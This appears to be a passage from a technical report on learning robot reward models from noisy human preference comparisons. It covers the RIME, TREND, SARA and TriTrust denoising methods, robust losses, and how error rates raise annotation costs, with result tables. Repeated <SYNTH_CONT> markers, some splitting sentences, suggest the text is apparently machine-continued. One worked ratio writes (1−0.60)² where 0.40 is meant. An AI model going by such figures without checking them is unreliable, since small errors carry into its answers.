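More recent methods try to predict whether the teacher will find a pair difficult. *DAPPER* (2025), a method for teaching skills to robots, includes a study of how people's answers depend on the difference between two policies. The study set a target and counted the policy closer to it as the correct answer. People judged about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they chose one, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difference, and always right once the difference exceeded 0.3 on the study's scale.

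These figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors forced choices would add. Of 100 very similar pairs, people would call 60 indistinguishable and answer the other 40, with at most 8 errors. If they had to guess on the 60, they would get about 30 more wrong, and the error rate could reach 38%. If they could decline, at most 20% of their answers would be wrong, but each answer would take two and a half questions on average.

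*CLARIFY* (2025) uses the teacher's responses to learn which pairs are clear. It represents each segment as an embedding, a list of numbers. One part of its training loss moves two embeddings apart if the teacher could distinguish the segments and together if not. A second part uses the teacher's preferences to arrange the embeddings of better and worse segments consistently. The program can then use the distance between two embeddings to select pairs the teacher is likely to find clear. In an experiment, people found the selected pairs easier to distinguish, and labelling became more efficient.

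This kind of filter should not be too strict. An agent that has nearly mastered a task produces mostly similar segments, so rejecting all close pairs would leave few useful questions. The embedding in CLARIFY also has to learn from the teacher's own responses, so it has little data in the first session. It seems sensible to discard the pairs that people probably can't distinguish and then use disagreement to choose among the rest. This favours questions that the teacher can answer but whose answers the reward model can't yet predict.

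Selection also affects how a project should measure its error rate. In the earlier example, the same teacher was wrong on 21% of random pairs and 31% of selected ones. A check on random pairs would therefore underestimate the errors in the training data, so the project should sample from the questions the program asks.

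## Finding and correcting wrong comparisons

Even well-chosen questions get some wrong answers. Denoising methods try to find those answers and drop them, give them less weight or reverse them. These methods don't have access to the correct answers, so they need some other sign that an answer is wrong. RIME, which Cheng and colleagues built on PEBBLE, treats a conflict with the reward model's prediction as that sign. This works well when the errors are random, but it can fail when the teacher and the model make the same mistakes.

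### Why random errors stand out

Neural networks tend to learn regular patterns before they memorise exceptions. In the earlier example, one of ten similar comparisons is wrong. An untrained reward model gives both segments about the same reward sum, so the loss for each answer has a gradient of size 0.5 with respect to the difference between the sums. The nine correct answers have a combined gradient of 4.5, which outweighs the opposing 0.5 from the wrong answer, so the model learns the correct pattern first. Once the difference reaches 2.2, each correct answer has a loss of 0.11 and the wrong one has a loss of 2.3, which makes the wrong answer easy to identify.

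The forces balance at that difference if the pairs are all alike. But no two pairs of segments are exactly alike, and a large network can eventually use small details to fit the wrong answer as an exception. The loss on that answer then falls to the level of the others, so a filter has to be applied before this happens.

### How RIME sets its threshold

RIME measures the conflict between an answer and the model's prediction by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. When the teacher has chosen one of the segments, it equals the cross-entropy loss:

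$$D = -\ln P(\text{the teacher's answer})$$

The divergence is 0.11 for an answer the model gives a 90% probability and 2.3 for one it gives 10%.

Cheng and colleagues derive their threshold by assuming that the loss on every correct answer is at most ρ:

1. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$.
2. It gives the opposite answer to the same pair at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$.
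3. A wrong answer therefore has a divergence of at least $-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho})$, which is about $-\ln\rho + \rho/2$ when ρ is small.

If ρ is 0.1, correct answers have divergences of at most 0.1 and wrong ones have divergences of at least 2.35, so any threshold between those values separates them perfectly. The gap closes when ρ reaches ln 2 (about 0.69), where the model gives some correct answer a probability of only 50%. For larger ρ, a correct and a wrong answer can have the same divergence. The theorem therefore guarantees a clean separation only if the model already predicts every correct answer, which a model that has just started learning won't do.

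The threshold in RIME adds some tolerance:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t \cdot s_{KL}$$

The program has no record of which answers are correct, so it sets ρ to the highest divergence among the answers it used in the previous update. ρ starts at infinity, which lets every answer through. The constant α is 0.5, as in the theorem. The last term depends on $s_{KL}$, the standard deviation of the divergences, which Cheng and colleagues expect to be high when the agent has reached unfamiliar situations and the model's predictions fluctuate. Its weight $\beta_t$ falls steadily from 3 to 1, over 60 rounds of reward training on the locomotion tasks and 600 on the manipulation tasks.

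If ρ is 0.7 and $s_{KL}$ is 0.5, then with $\beta_t$ at 3 the threshold is 2.21, and the filter keeps any answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 11%. With $\beta_t$ at 1, the threshold is 1.21 and the minimum probability rises to 30%. The program stores the answers it drops and tests them again at every update, so a wrongly dropped answer can return once the model has improved.

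### One answer kept, one dropped and one reversed

RIME also has a fixed upper threshold of 3 ln 10, or 6.9. An answer above it has a predicted probability of less than 0.1%, and the program reverses it. Answers between the two thresholds are the ones it drops. On Walker, the lower threshold settled at 0.972 by the end of training, which gives these results for three answers:

| Model's probability for the teacher's answer | Predicted lead of the other segment | Divergence | Result |
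|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.92 | Kept |
| 5% | 2.9 | 3.00 | Dropped |
| 0.05% | 7.6 | 7.60 | Reversed |

The kept answer contradicts the model, which rates the other segment slightly higher. Keeping such answers is essential, because a filter that passed only the answers the model already predicted would remove every answer that could correct the model.

A filter that is too strict can do worse than no filter. When the model gives both answers to a comparison equal probability, each has a divergence of 0.69, so a fixed lower threshold of 0.5 drops every answer about pairs the model has not yet learned to judge. In an experiment on Walker with a 30% error rate, this threshold gave an average return of 98, compared with 431 for PEBBLE with no filter. The best fixed threshold, 1.1, gave 468, and RIME's changing threshold gave 741.

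The reversal rule is closely related to SURF's pseudo-labels. When the program reverses a teacher's answer, the model gives the new answer a probability above 99.9%, and 0.999 is also the strictest confidence threshold that SURF used. The reversed answer has a gradient below 0.001, so it changes the model very little at that moment. The main benefit should come from removing the original answer, which would have had a gradient of almost 1 in the opposite direction.

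### What each part contributes

Cheng and colleagues removed parts of RIME to see what each one adds. Walker agents learned from 500 comparisons at a 10% error rate and 1,000 at 30%. Button Press agents learned from 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons at the same two error rates. Each result is an average of five runs.

| Version | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | Button Press, 10% | Button Press, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
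| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| Warm start alone | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| Filter alone (drops and reverses) | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
| Warm start, reverses only | 886 | 492 | 90% | 35% |
| Warm start, drops only | 842 | 693 | 97% | 51% |
| Full RIME | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

At a 30% error rate on Walker, the warm start alone adds 52 points and the filter alone adds 26, but together they add 310. Without the warm start, the filter checks the first answers against a reward model with random weights. It may then drop correct answers and keep wrong ones, and the next model learns from that selection. On Button Press, the filter alone raises the success rate from 22% to 65%, probably because 20,000 comparisons are enough to recover from early mistakes.

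The evidence for reversing answers is weaker. Adding reversal to a version that only drops answers raised the averages in all four columns, but the gain on Walker at 30% was 48 points, with a standard deviation between runs of about 150, and the gain on Button Press was 29 points, with a standard deviation of almost 30. A project that doesn't want to overwrite its teacher's answers could therefore skip reversal and still get most of the benefit.

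Cheng and colleagues also found RIME sensitive to the weight of its tolerance term on Walker, where a higher upper threshold of 4 ln 10 worked better than the standard one. With 1,000 comparisons, RIME failed on Cheetah at an error rate of 40% and on Walker at 45%. As the error rate approaches 50%, the correct answers no longer form a much stronger pattern than the errors.

With the error-free Oracle teacher, RIME scored at least as well as PEBBLE on all four tasks, including 959 against 877 on Walker, even though any answers its filter dropped were correct. With the Myopic teacher, it scored 952 against PEBBLE's 763 on Walker. Some of this advantage may come from the warm start.

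### Losses that limit the damage

It is also possible to keep every answer and change the loss so that a wrong one does less harm. Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with four general methods for learning from unreliable labels, each added to PEBBLE:

- **Label smoothing** trains the model towards 95% instead of 100%, as SEER does.
- **Mean absolute error** uses the distance between the answer and the predicted probability as the loss.
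- **Truncated cross-entropy** uses only the first four terms of a series that would add up to the ordinary loss.
- **Adaptive denoising training (ADT)** drops the answers with the largest losses, starting with none and rising to 30% of them.

In the example from the start of the report, the model gives the better segment a probability of 95.3%, and the teacher wrongly picks the other one. The second column of the table below shows how strongly that answer influences the model under each method. The other columns show the results at a 30% error rate.

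| Method | Pull of the wrong answer | Walker (return) | Quadruped (return) | Button Press (success) | Hammer (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.95 | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 0.90 | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.17 | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.05 | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| ADT | 0 if dropped | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 0 if dropped | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

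Label smoothing did slightly worse than plain PEBBLE on three of the four tasks. This may be because it hardly reduces the influence of an answer that contradicts the model's prediction, as shown in the second column.

Mean absolute error reduces the influence of wrong answers much further. A wrong answer has exactly as much effect as a correct one about the same pair, so the model learns whichever answer is more common. But a correct answer also has little effect when the model is confidently wrong, so serious mistakes are slow to correct. Truncated cross-entropy is a compromise, with a wrong answer having about 3.5 times the effect of a correct one instead of 20 times.

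The two methods that drop answers did best on every task, but the comparison between them is not quite fair because each had an advantage. ADT's maximum of 30% matched the true error rate, which a real project would have to estimate. RIME had a warm start, which the other methods lacked. Without it, RIME's filter scored 457 on Walker and 65% on Button Press, below ADT's 572 and 74%. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, but they are no evidence that RIME's more elaborate threshold works better than dropping a fixed share of the answers.

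### Five students and a backflip

In all of these tests, a script made the errors. To test RIME with human feedback, Cheng and colleagues had the five students mentioned earlier teach the one-legged hopper to do a backflip, telling them only that the agent should learn backflips. Each student taught one RIME agent and one PEBBLE agent, giving each 100 comparisons in sessions of 10. The program mixed the two agents' clips so that the students didn't know which agent they were judging, and it kept each student's answers separate. The judging took about five minutes per student, or 20 including the waits while the agents trained.

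RIME produced agents that could do several backflips in a row, even though nearly 40% of the answers contradicted the hand-written reward. Its learning curves were clearly better than PEBBLE's.

RIME did better here than the scripted experiments suggested it would. On Cheetah, it failed with 1,000 comparisons at a 40% error rate, but it succeeded on the backflip with only 100 comparisons from the students. The backflip may be easier to teach, but the students' disagreements with the reward were probably also less harmful than random errors.

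Many of them may have been guesses about pairs that hardly mattered. Early in training, the hopper mostly falls over, and neither clip shows anything like a backflip. If a student judged every clear difference correctly but guessed on the other 80% of pairs, 40% of the answers would still contradict the reward. The CartPole results suggested that guesses about near-identical clips do little damage.

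Other disagreements may not have been errors. The hand-written reward is one expert's formula for a backflip, and a student might reasonably have preferred a slower flip with a clean landing to a faster one that ended in a fall. RIME can't distinguish such an answer from a mistake, so it can drop or reverse a sound judgement because it conflicts with the pattern in most of that student's answers.

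Showing the students some of the pairs twice would have helped distinguish these explanations, because guesses are more likely than real preferences to change on a second viewing. Until someone does this, the experiment shows that RIME can learn from novices who often disagree with an expert's formula, but not that it can correct a true error rate of 40% with only 100 comparisons.

### When the teacher and the model make the same mistakes

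The filter relies on errors being irregular. Li and colleagues tested RIME with their feature-dependent noise. The table shows the average return over five runs at error rates of 10% and 30%.

| Noise | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | Cheetah, 10% | Cheetah, 30% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 | 363 | 652 | 473 | 575 | 313 |
| Similarity (distance) | 777 | 517 | 585 | 381 | 443 | 214 |
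| Similarity (autoencoder) | 884 | 663 | 601 | 369 | 402 | 230 |
| Feature magnitude | 905 | 625 | 642 | 440 | 568 | 216 |
| Margin | 918 | 498 | 550 | 182 | 460 | 195 |
| Distance hybrid | 762 | 369 | 562 | 295 | 326 | 156 |
| Autoencoder hybrid | 829 | 267 | 569 | 433 | 523 | 150 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 728 | 338 | 522 | 403 | 478 | 130 |
| Adversarial | 898 | 550 | 565 | 408 | 508 | 85 |

At a 10% error rate, the return was lower than under uniform noise in 20 of 24 cases. All four exceptions were on Walker, where RIME did better under autoencoder similarity, magnitude, margin and adversarial noise than under uniform noise. On three manipulation tasks with the same error rate, the return was lower in all 15 cases.

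These counts make the effect look more regular than it is. They give a gap of 7 points the same weight as a gap of 249, and every case for a task is compared with the same uniform-noise average. If the five uniform runs on Quadruped happened to go well, all eight comparisons on that task would look worse. On the locomotion tasks, the share was only 46% at an error rate of 20% and rose again to 75% at 30%.

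A lower return also doesn't prove that the filter missed the errors, since some kinds of error might do more damage with any method. The PEBBLE results help separate the two explanations. On Quadruped with 10% uniform noise, RIME averaged 575 and PEBBLE 268. With the distance hybrid, which puts errors on pairs that look alike and that the model is unsure about, RIME averaged 326 and PEBBLE 308. The hybrid noise was no worse for PEBBLE than uniform noise, but it removed almost all of RIME's advantage.

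Margin noise is the clearest example of how errors get past the filter. It reverses the answers for pairs to which the model gives a probability near 50%. These answers have a divergence of about 0.69, below the threshold of 0.972, so the filter keeps them all. The model needs answers about such pairs to learn finer distinctions, but the reversed ones always train it toward the wrong preference.

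If a teacher's errors are consistent, the filter can drop or reverse correct answers. Suppose a teacher usually prefers a walker that leans forward, and the model has learned to give leaning 0.1 more reward per step than walking upright. Over 50 steps, the difference is 5. When the teacher correctly chooses an upright segment, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.7%, and the filter drops it. If the difference grows to 0.14 per step, the probability falls to 0.09% and the filter reverses the answer. In both cases, the wrong answers match the model's predictions, so they have low divergences and the filter keeps them.

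The adversarial noise is designed to exploit this weakness. On Quadruped, the return fell to 85 at a 30% error rate. On Walker, however, RIME did better with adversarial noise than with uniform noise at every error rate. A likely reason is that a wrong answer the model already predicts produces a small gradient. It reinforces an existing mistake but doesn't create many new ones, so its effect depends on how good the model already is.

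RIME's benefit under uniform noise is well supported on Quadruped but uncertain on Walker, where two groups got conflicting results. At 30% uniform noise on Walker, Li and colleagues measured an average return of 363 for RIME and 535 for PEBBLE, while Cheng and colleagues reported 741 and 431 in the original paper with the same number of comparisons. The 378-point difference for RIME is unlikely to be due to chance, so the two set-ups probably differ in some way that neither group identifies. On Quadruped, the results agree closely. Li and colleagues measured 313 for RIME and 130 for PEBBLE, and Cheng and colleagues reported 301 and 125.

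A team that knows what kind of errors its teacher makes can do better than a general filter. In a further test on Walker, Li and colleagues gave the teacher similarity noise and trained the model only on the pairs that were least alike. Keeping a share of pairs equal to the share of correct answers consistently outperformed RIME alone. Keeping half the pairs, without using the true error rate, also helped at error rates of 30% and 40%.

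The simplest safeguard is to check some of the filter's decisions by hand. If a careful reviewer finds that most of the dropped answers were correct, the model has probably learned the teacher's bias, and a stricter filter would make matters worse. The reviewer should also check some of the kept answers, because the filter keeps errors that the teacher and the model share.

### Three models that check one another

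Later methods try to make the filter less dependent on a single model's judgement. Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, train three reward models and let each one choose training data for another:

1. Each model computes its loss on every comparison in a batch.
2. It selects the 60% of comparisons with the smallest losses.
3. The first model's selection goes to the second, the second's to the third, and the third's to the first.
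4. Each model trains only on the selection it receives.

A model that has memorised a wrong answer will select it again, but for another model to train on. The second model started from different weights and saw the data in a different order, so it may not have memorised the same answer and can give it a high loss when it selects data in turn. In a test on Hammer at a 40% error rate, exchanging selections worked better than letting each model train on its own, and both worked better than PEBBLE.

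The exchange raised the share of correct answers in the training data on Hammer from 60% to about 80%. The 60 answers selected out of every 100 would then include about 48 correct and 12 wrong ones. The method would have discarded 28 of the 40 wrong answers, along with 12 of the 60 correct ones. It discards more correct answers when the teacher is better. If 80 out of 100 answers are correct, selecting 60 means losing at least 20 correct ones, however well the models choose. Huang and colleagues suggest matching the selected share to the estimated share of correct answers, which is another use for a measured error rate.

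TREND also needs one to three expert demonstrations of the task. The policy first learns to copy them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase, and then continues to train partly on them. With one demonstration for Button Press, two for Drawer Open and three for Hammer, TREND achieved success rates above 80% on all three tasks at a 40% error rate. Huang and colleagues gave the same demonstrations to PEBBLE and RIME, and TREND still did better.

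The demonstrations account for much of the result, though. On Button Press at a 40% error rate, the three models without a demonstration succeeded about 40% of the time, and adding one demonstration raised this to about 90%. PEBBLE with the demonstration avoided complete failure but did not perform well. The 40% figure is more relevant for behaviours that nobody can demonstrate, such as a backflip.

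Huang and colleagues mostly used uniform noise, but they also trained agents on answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from 2024. On Drawer Open, 36.4% of its answers were wrong. TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for a method that had one demonstration but no filter. On Hammer and Button Press, the error rate reached 50%, and TREND also performed poorly.

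Three models can correct one another's accidental mistakes, but they all learn from the same teacher. If the teacher consistently favours leaning, all three will learn to favour it and pass one another the same wrong answers. Nobody seems to have tested TREND with feature-dependent noise. Li and colleagues wanted to include TREND in their experiments but found no public code.

### Rewarding similarity to preferred behaviour

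SARA, the method that Rajaram and colleagues propose, doesn't look for individual wrong answers. It breaks up the pairs and puts all the chosen segments in one set and all the rejected ones in another. If the teacher called a tie, both segments go into both sets. The method then works as follows:

1. One network compresses each segment into a vector.
2. The program splits each set at random into two groups, and a second network combines the vectors in each group into a single one.
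3. Training moves the two vectors for preferred groups closer together, does the same for the two rejected groups, and moves preferred and rejected groups apart. The groups change in every round.
4. After training, the networks turn the whole preferred set into one vector, $z_p$.
5. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between $z_p$ and the vector for the agent's behaviour up to that step. This is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

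A wrong answer puts a poor segment among the hundreds in the preferred set. It has little in common with most of the others, so it should have little influence on the combined vector. In the ordinary method, the same answer directly trains the model to rank the poor segment above the good one.

A drawback of SARA is that it discards the information about which segments were paired. A mediocre segment that beat a terrible one counts as preferred, and an excellent segment that narrowly lost counts as rejected, even though both comparisons were correct. This should matter most when the comparisons are accurate and the differences between paired segments are small.

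Rajaram and colleagues trained agents on fixed recordings, with 100 to 500 human comparisons per task, and reversed 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the answers that weren't ties. They compared SARA with Preference Transformer, with a version of it that uses ADT, and with DPPO. Averaging their normalised scores over six tasks gives the following:

| Answers reversed | Preference Transformer | With ADT | DPPO | SARA |
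|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77 | 75 | 70 | 78 |
| 10% | 77 | 74 | 68 | 78 |
| 20% | 67 | 71 | 55 | 78 |
| 40% | 61 | 64 | 52 | 71 |

SARA's average hardly changes when up to 20% of the answers are reversed, while Preference Transformer loses 10 points and DPPO loses 14. The true error rates were probably higher than those in the first column, because the original answers came from people, who make mistakes. If 15% of the original answers were wrong, reversing 20% of all answers at random would bring the total to 29%.

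SARA isn't the best choice for every task. On a set of hopper recordings that included expert behaviour, DPPO scored 108 with the original answers and SARA scored 80. With 20% of the answers reversed, DPPO fell to 29 and SARA scored 85. Rajaram and colleagues present SARA as an option when annotators are unreliable rather than as a general replacement for the Bradley-Terry approach.

SARA has not yet been adapted to an agent that keeps practising and asking for new comparisons. That could be difficult, because what counts as preferred behaviour changes as the agent improves. Segments that won early comparisons, when the agent could barely stand, would still belong to the preferred set once it could walk. SARA also has no protection against a shared bias. If most of the preferred segments show the agent leaning, their common vector will represent leaning.

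### Learning whom to trust

When several people answer the questions, knowing who gave each answer provides more information than any of the methods above use. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, propose TriTrust, which learns a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each annotator $k$ along with the reward model. It changes the Bradley-Terry formula to

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R_A - R_B)}}$$

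Suppose the reward model gives segment A a reward sum 3 higher than segment B's. For an annotator with a trust value of 1, the formula predicts the usual 95% chance of choosing A. For a trust value of 0, it predicts 50% whatever the segments show, so that annotator's answers have no effect on the reward model. For a trust value of −1, it predicts 5%, so if that annotator chooses B, the answer counts as evidence for A.

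The trust values start equal and change during training. The gradient raises an annotator's value if their answers usually agree with the model's ranking, and lowers it, eventually below zero, if they usually contradict it. Random answers pull the value towards zero on average. The method requires a record of who made each comparison, but no additional comparisons, because annotators don't need to judge the same pairs.

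Negative trust makes it possible to learn from someone who has misunderstood the instructions and, for example, marks the worse segment each time. RIME could in principle reverse each of this person's answers separately, but only once the model was almost certain about that pair. TriTrust can learn from the person's whole record that the answers are reversed.

Reversing every reward and every trust value at once leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so the answers alone can't show whether three annotators are right and two are reversed, or the other way round. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable annotators outnumber reversed ones. The reward model starts at zero and at first weights all annotators equally, so the larger group's answers determine which of the two solutions it learns.

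In synthetic experiments where most annotators were reliable, TriTrust found the right direction about 99% of the time. On four simulated control tasks, it outperformed PEBBLE, RIME and MCP, which augments the comparisons to reduce the effect of wrong ones. RIME and MCP assess each comparison separately and can't use an annotator's record, so tests with annotators whose answers are consistently reversed favour TriTrust.

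Real annotators are less likely to be consistently reliable or consistently reversed. Someone may judge walking well but balance badly, and a single trust value can only average the two. A shared misunderstanding is worse. If four of five annotators wrongly believe that large torques mean instability, the model will learn their view and give the fifth, who is right, a low or negative trust value. If one person answers all the questions, there is nobody to compare them with, and the trust value can only rescale the rewards.

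## Paying for more comparisons or for better ones

No filter or trust value catches every wrong answer, so a project can either buy more comparisons, so that correct answers outweigh the wrong ones, or pay for more careful answers. A standard formula helps compare the two options. If errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, an error rate of ε multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 1/(1 − 2ε)².

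### What random errors cost

Take many pairs of the same kind, such as a long stride against a short one. Suppose that a teacher who made no mistakes would prefer the long stride in a share $p$ of them. If the teacher reverses each answer with probability ε, the share becomes

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

The errors shrink the lead over 50% by a factor of 1 − 2ε. They don't shrink the chance variation, which has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$ over $n$ comparisons, or about $1/(2\sqrt n)$ when $q$ is near 50%. Measured in standard errors, the lead is therefore about

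$$(2p-1)(1-2\varepsilon)\sqrt n$$

To keep the ratio of the lead to its standard error constant as the error rate ε rises, the number of comparisons $n$ has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². For example, if error-free comparisons favor one option 60% of the time, its lead over 50% is 10 points. With 100 such comparisons, the standard error is about 5 points, so the lead is two standard errors. At an error rate of 30%, the lead shrinks to 4 points, so the standard error has to fall to 2 points, which takes about 625 comparisons.

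| Error rate | Value of one answer, (1 − 2ε)² | Comparisons needed per error-free one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 25 |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a version of this rule for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They showed that, with a loss corrected for errors, the trained model's shortfall from the best possible one is at most of the order of

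$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters. Holding this limit constant again requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. The proof assumes that errors strike at random with a known probability below 50%, that the model is linear in a fixed set of features (apart from a final normalisation), and that the comparisons cover those features well.

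A robot that learns from comparisons meets few of these conditions. Its reward model is a deep network, and its training data depend on earlier answers.

The rule also underestimates how many extra comparisons are needed for clear pairs. If an accurate teacher would choose A 95% of the time, error-free answers vary very little, and errors both add variation and shrink A's lead. Estimating the reward difference as precisely as without errors then takes about 4 times as many comparisons at a 10% error rate and 30 times as many at 30%.

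### Errors that more comparisons cannot outweigh

At the same average error rate, errors that follow a pattern can do less harm, or far more, than errors that don't. A teacher who guesses on 60% of pairs and is always right on the rest gets 30% of all answers wrong. If the training could ignore the guesses, 100 answers would be worth 40 error-free ones, whereas the rule gives only 16. Guesses on near-identical clips come close to this case.

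A second teacher is also wrong 30% of the time, but always on the same kind of pair, such as pairs in which one walker leans forward. Buying more answers from this teacher increases the reward model's confidence that leaning is good. Spending more helps only if it buys better answers, through clearer instructions or a different teacher.

Errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, like those of the Stoc teacher, matter less in the long run. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives the same long-run limit on performance with or without them. But for any finite number of comparisons, they weaken the guarantee by an amount that depends on the size of the noise relative to the differences in true reward.

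### What doubling the budget achieved

Cheng and colleagues measured how much extra comparisons make up for errors in RIME, which filters out suspect answers, and PEBBLE, which doesn't. In the table, N is 500 comparisons on Walker, 2,000 on Quadruped and 10,000 on Button Press. Each result is an average of five runs.

| Method and task | 10% errors, N | 20%, N | 20%, 2N | 30%, N | 30%, 2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
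| RIME, Walker | 909 | 806 | 894 | 493 | 741 |
| RIME, Quadruped | 484 | 400 | 477 | 117 | 301 |
| RIME, Button Press | 99.9% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 38.8% | 80.0% |
| PEBBLE, Walker | 749 | 490 | 656 | 230 | 431 |
| PEBBLE, Quadruped | 292 | 171 | 212 | 125 | 165 |
| PEBBLE, Button Press | 93.1% | 21.6% | 26.2% | 17.8% | 22.0% |

An answer is worth 0.64 at a 10% error rate and 0.16 at 30%, so by the formula a project needs four times as many comparisons at the higher rate, or 2,000 on Walker and 40,000 on Button Press. Doubling the comparisons supplies only half of that, so the formula predicts an incomplete recovery. RIME regained about 60% of the lost return on Walker, half on Quadruped and two thirds of the lost success on Button Press.

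The columns for 20% errors are a stricter test. Going from 10% to 20% errors should take 1.8 times as many comparisons, so doubling them should be enough. With twice as many comparisons, RIME matched its score at 10% errors, within the variation between runs, but PEBBLE remained below its own on all three tasks. PEBBLE's gaps on Walker and Quadruped could be chance, but on Button Press doubling the comparisons raised its success rate only from 22% to 26%, compared with 93% at 10% errors.

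The formula assumes that errors average out, but they may not if PEBBLE's reward model memorises them, because buying more answers at the same error rate gives it more errors to memorise. If memorisation is the reason, a project needs a suitable loss or filter before it can get full value from a larger budget.

Cheng and colleagues report PEBBLE's score of 125 on Quadruped here for 2,000 comparisons, but they also set it beside RIME's 301, which came from 4,000. With 4,000 comparisons, PEBBLE's score would be 165, and RIME's lead would be somewhat smaller than it appeared in the comparison of denoising methods.

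In their main experiments, Cheng and colleagues increased the budgets at higher error rates by making each session larger. For Hammer, they used 20,000 comparisons at error rates below 20%, 40,000 at 20% and 25%, and 80,000 at 30%. The increase from 20,000 to 80,000 happens to match the fourfold increase in the formula. With 20,000 comparisons, RIME succeeded on 47% of attempts at 10% errors and on 2% at 30%. With the 80,000 used in the main experiments, it succeeded on 59% at 30%. This fits the rule, but the support is weak because the standard deviations are above 40 points. At three to five seconds per answer, 80,000 comparisons would take one person 67 to 111 hours.

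At 40% errors the rule fails even for RIME. On Walker, 8,000 comparisons should match the 909 that RIME scored with 500 at a 10% error rate. Cheng and colleagues went further:

| Comparisons on Walker | 40% errors | 45% errors | 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 498 | 164 | not tested |
| 5,000 | 501 | 211 | 145 |
| 10,000 | 555 | 313 | 217 |

At a 40% error rate, ten times as many comparisons added 57 points. Some of the differences are probably chance, because the score of 217 at a 50% error rate, where the answers contain no information about the task, was higher than the score for 5,000 comparisons. On Cheetah at a 40% error rate, the same tenfold increase raised the return from 247 to 393.

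RIME's filter may be a cause, because it drops correct answers once the reward model has learned a mistaken pattern. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a team whose teachers err 40% of the time shouldn't expect to reach good performance just by collecting 16 times as many comparisons.

### What a better annotator is worth

Suppose a project can choose between annotators who are wrong 5% of the time and annotators who are wrong 30% of the time. The formula puts the ratio of their answers' values at

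$$\frac{(1-0.10)^2}{(1-0.60)^2} = \frac{0.81}{0.16} \approx 5.1$$

One hundred answers from annotators who err 5% of the time are worth about 506 from annotators who err 30% of the time. If a careless answer costs 10 cents, a careful one is therefore worth up to 51 cents. The same ratio applies to time. An annotator who now spends four seconds on a pair could spend twenty, replaying both clips, and still contribute as much per hour if the error rate fell from 30% to 5%.

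Prices for human comparisons do vary this much. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models for language models, estimated the cost of each annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes to annotate. At $0.70 per pair, even the 5% annotator would be too expensive if 30% annotators were available at $0.10.

Training annotators can be more worthwhile than replacing them, especially when they start with high error rates. Lowering an error rate from 40% to 30% makes each answer four times as valuable, while lowering it from 10% to zero makes it only 1.6 times as valuable. Going from 30% to 20% multiplies the value by 2.25, so 1,000 answers are worth as much as 2,250 were before. At four seconds each, the 1,250 answers saved would have taken 83 minutes. Half an hour of instruction with example clips would take less time than it saved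 if it had this effect.

The ratio of 5.1 leaves out some differences between the two purchases. The cheaper one covers 506 pairs instead of 100, which helps if the agent's behaviour is varied and the reward model has seen little of it. But PEBBLE's results on Button Press suggest that errors harm some methods more than the formula assumes, which makes careful answers worth a larger premium for those methods.

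A project can use different kinds of annotators for different comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats choosing annotators and choosing comparisons as parts of the same design problem. Cheap annotators may be nearly as accurate as expensive ones on obvious pairs, so it would make sense to keep the expensive ones for pairs that only they can judge.

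### Asking three people the same question

Repeated comparisons are another way to buy quality. If three annotators judge the same pair independently and the majority decides, the result is wrong when two or three of them are wrong:

$$\varepsilon_3 = 3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3$$

If each answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority of three answers about the same pair is wrong with probability 0.189 + 0.027, or 21.6%. The majority's answer therefore has a value of (1 − 2 × 0.216)², or 0.32. Three answers about three different pairs are worth 3 × 0.16, or 0.48, so repeating a comparison three times provides about a third less value than making three new ones.

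Some of the loss arises because the vote counts a 3–0 result the same as a 2–1 result. With these annotators, a unanimous answer is wrong 7% of the time, but a 2–1 answer is wrong 30% of the time, the same rate as a single answer. Giving unanimous answers more weight raises the value to 0.12 per answer. Asking only two people and dropping the comparison when they disagree raises it to 0.14, which is still below 0.16.

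Repeating comparisons is even less efficient when annotators are more accurate. At an error rate of 10%, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but the value per answer is 0.30, compared with 0.64 for new comparisons, because most of the second and third answers agree with the first.

These figures also assume that the three people make unrelated mistakes. A majority vote can't correct a misunderstanding that they share.

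### When repetition still pays

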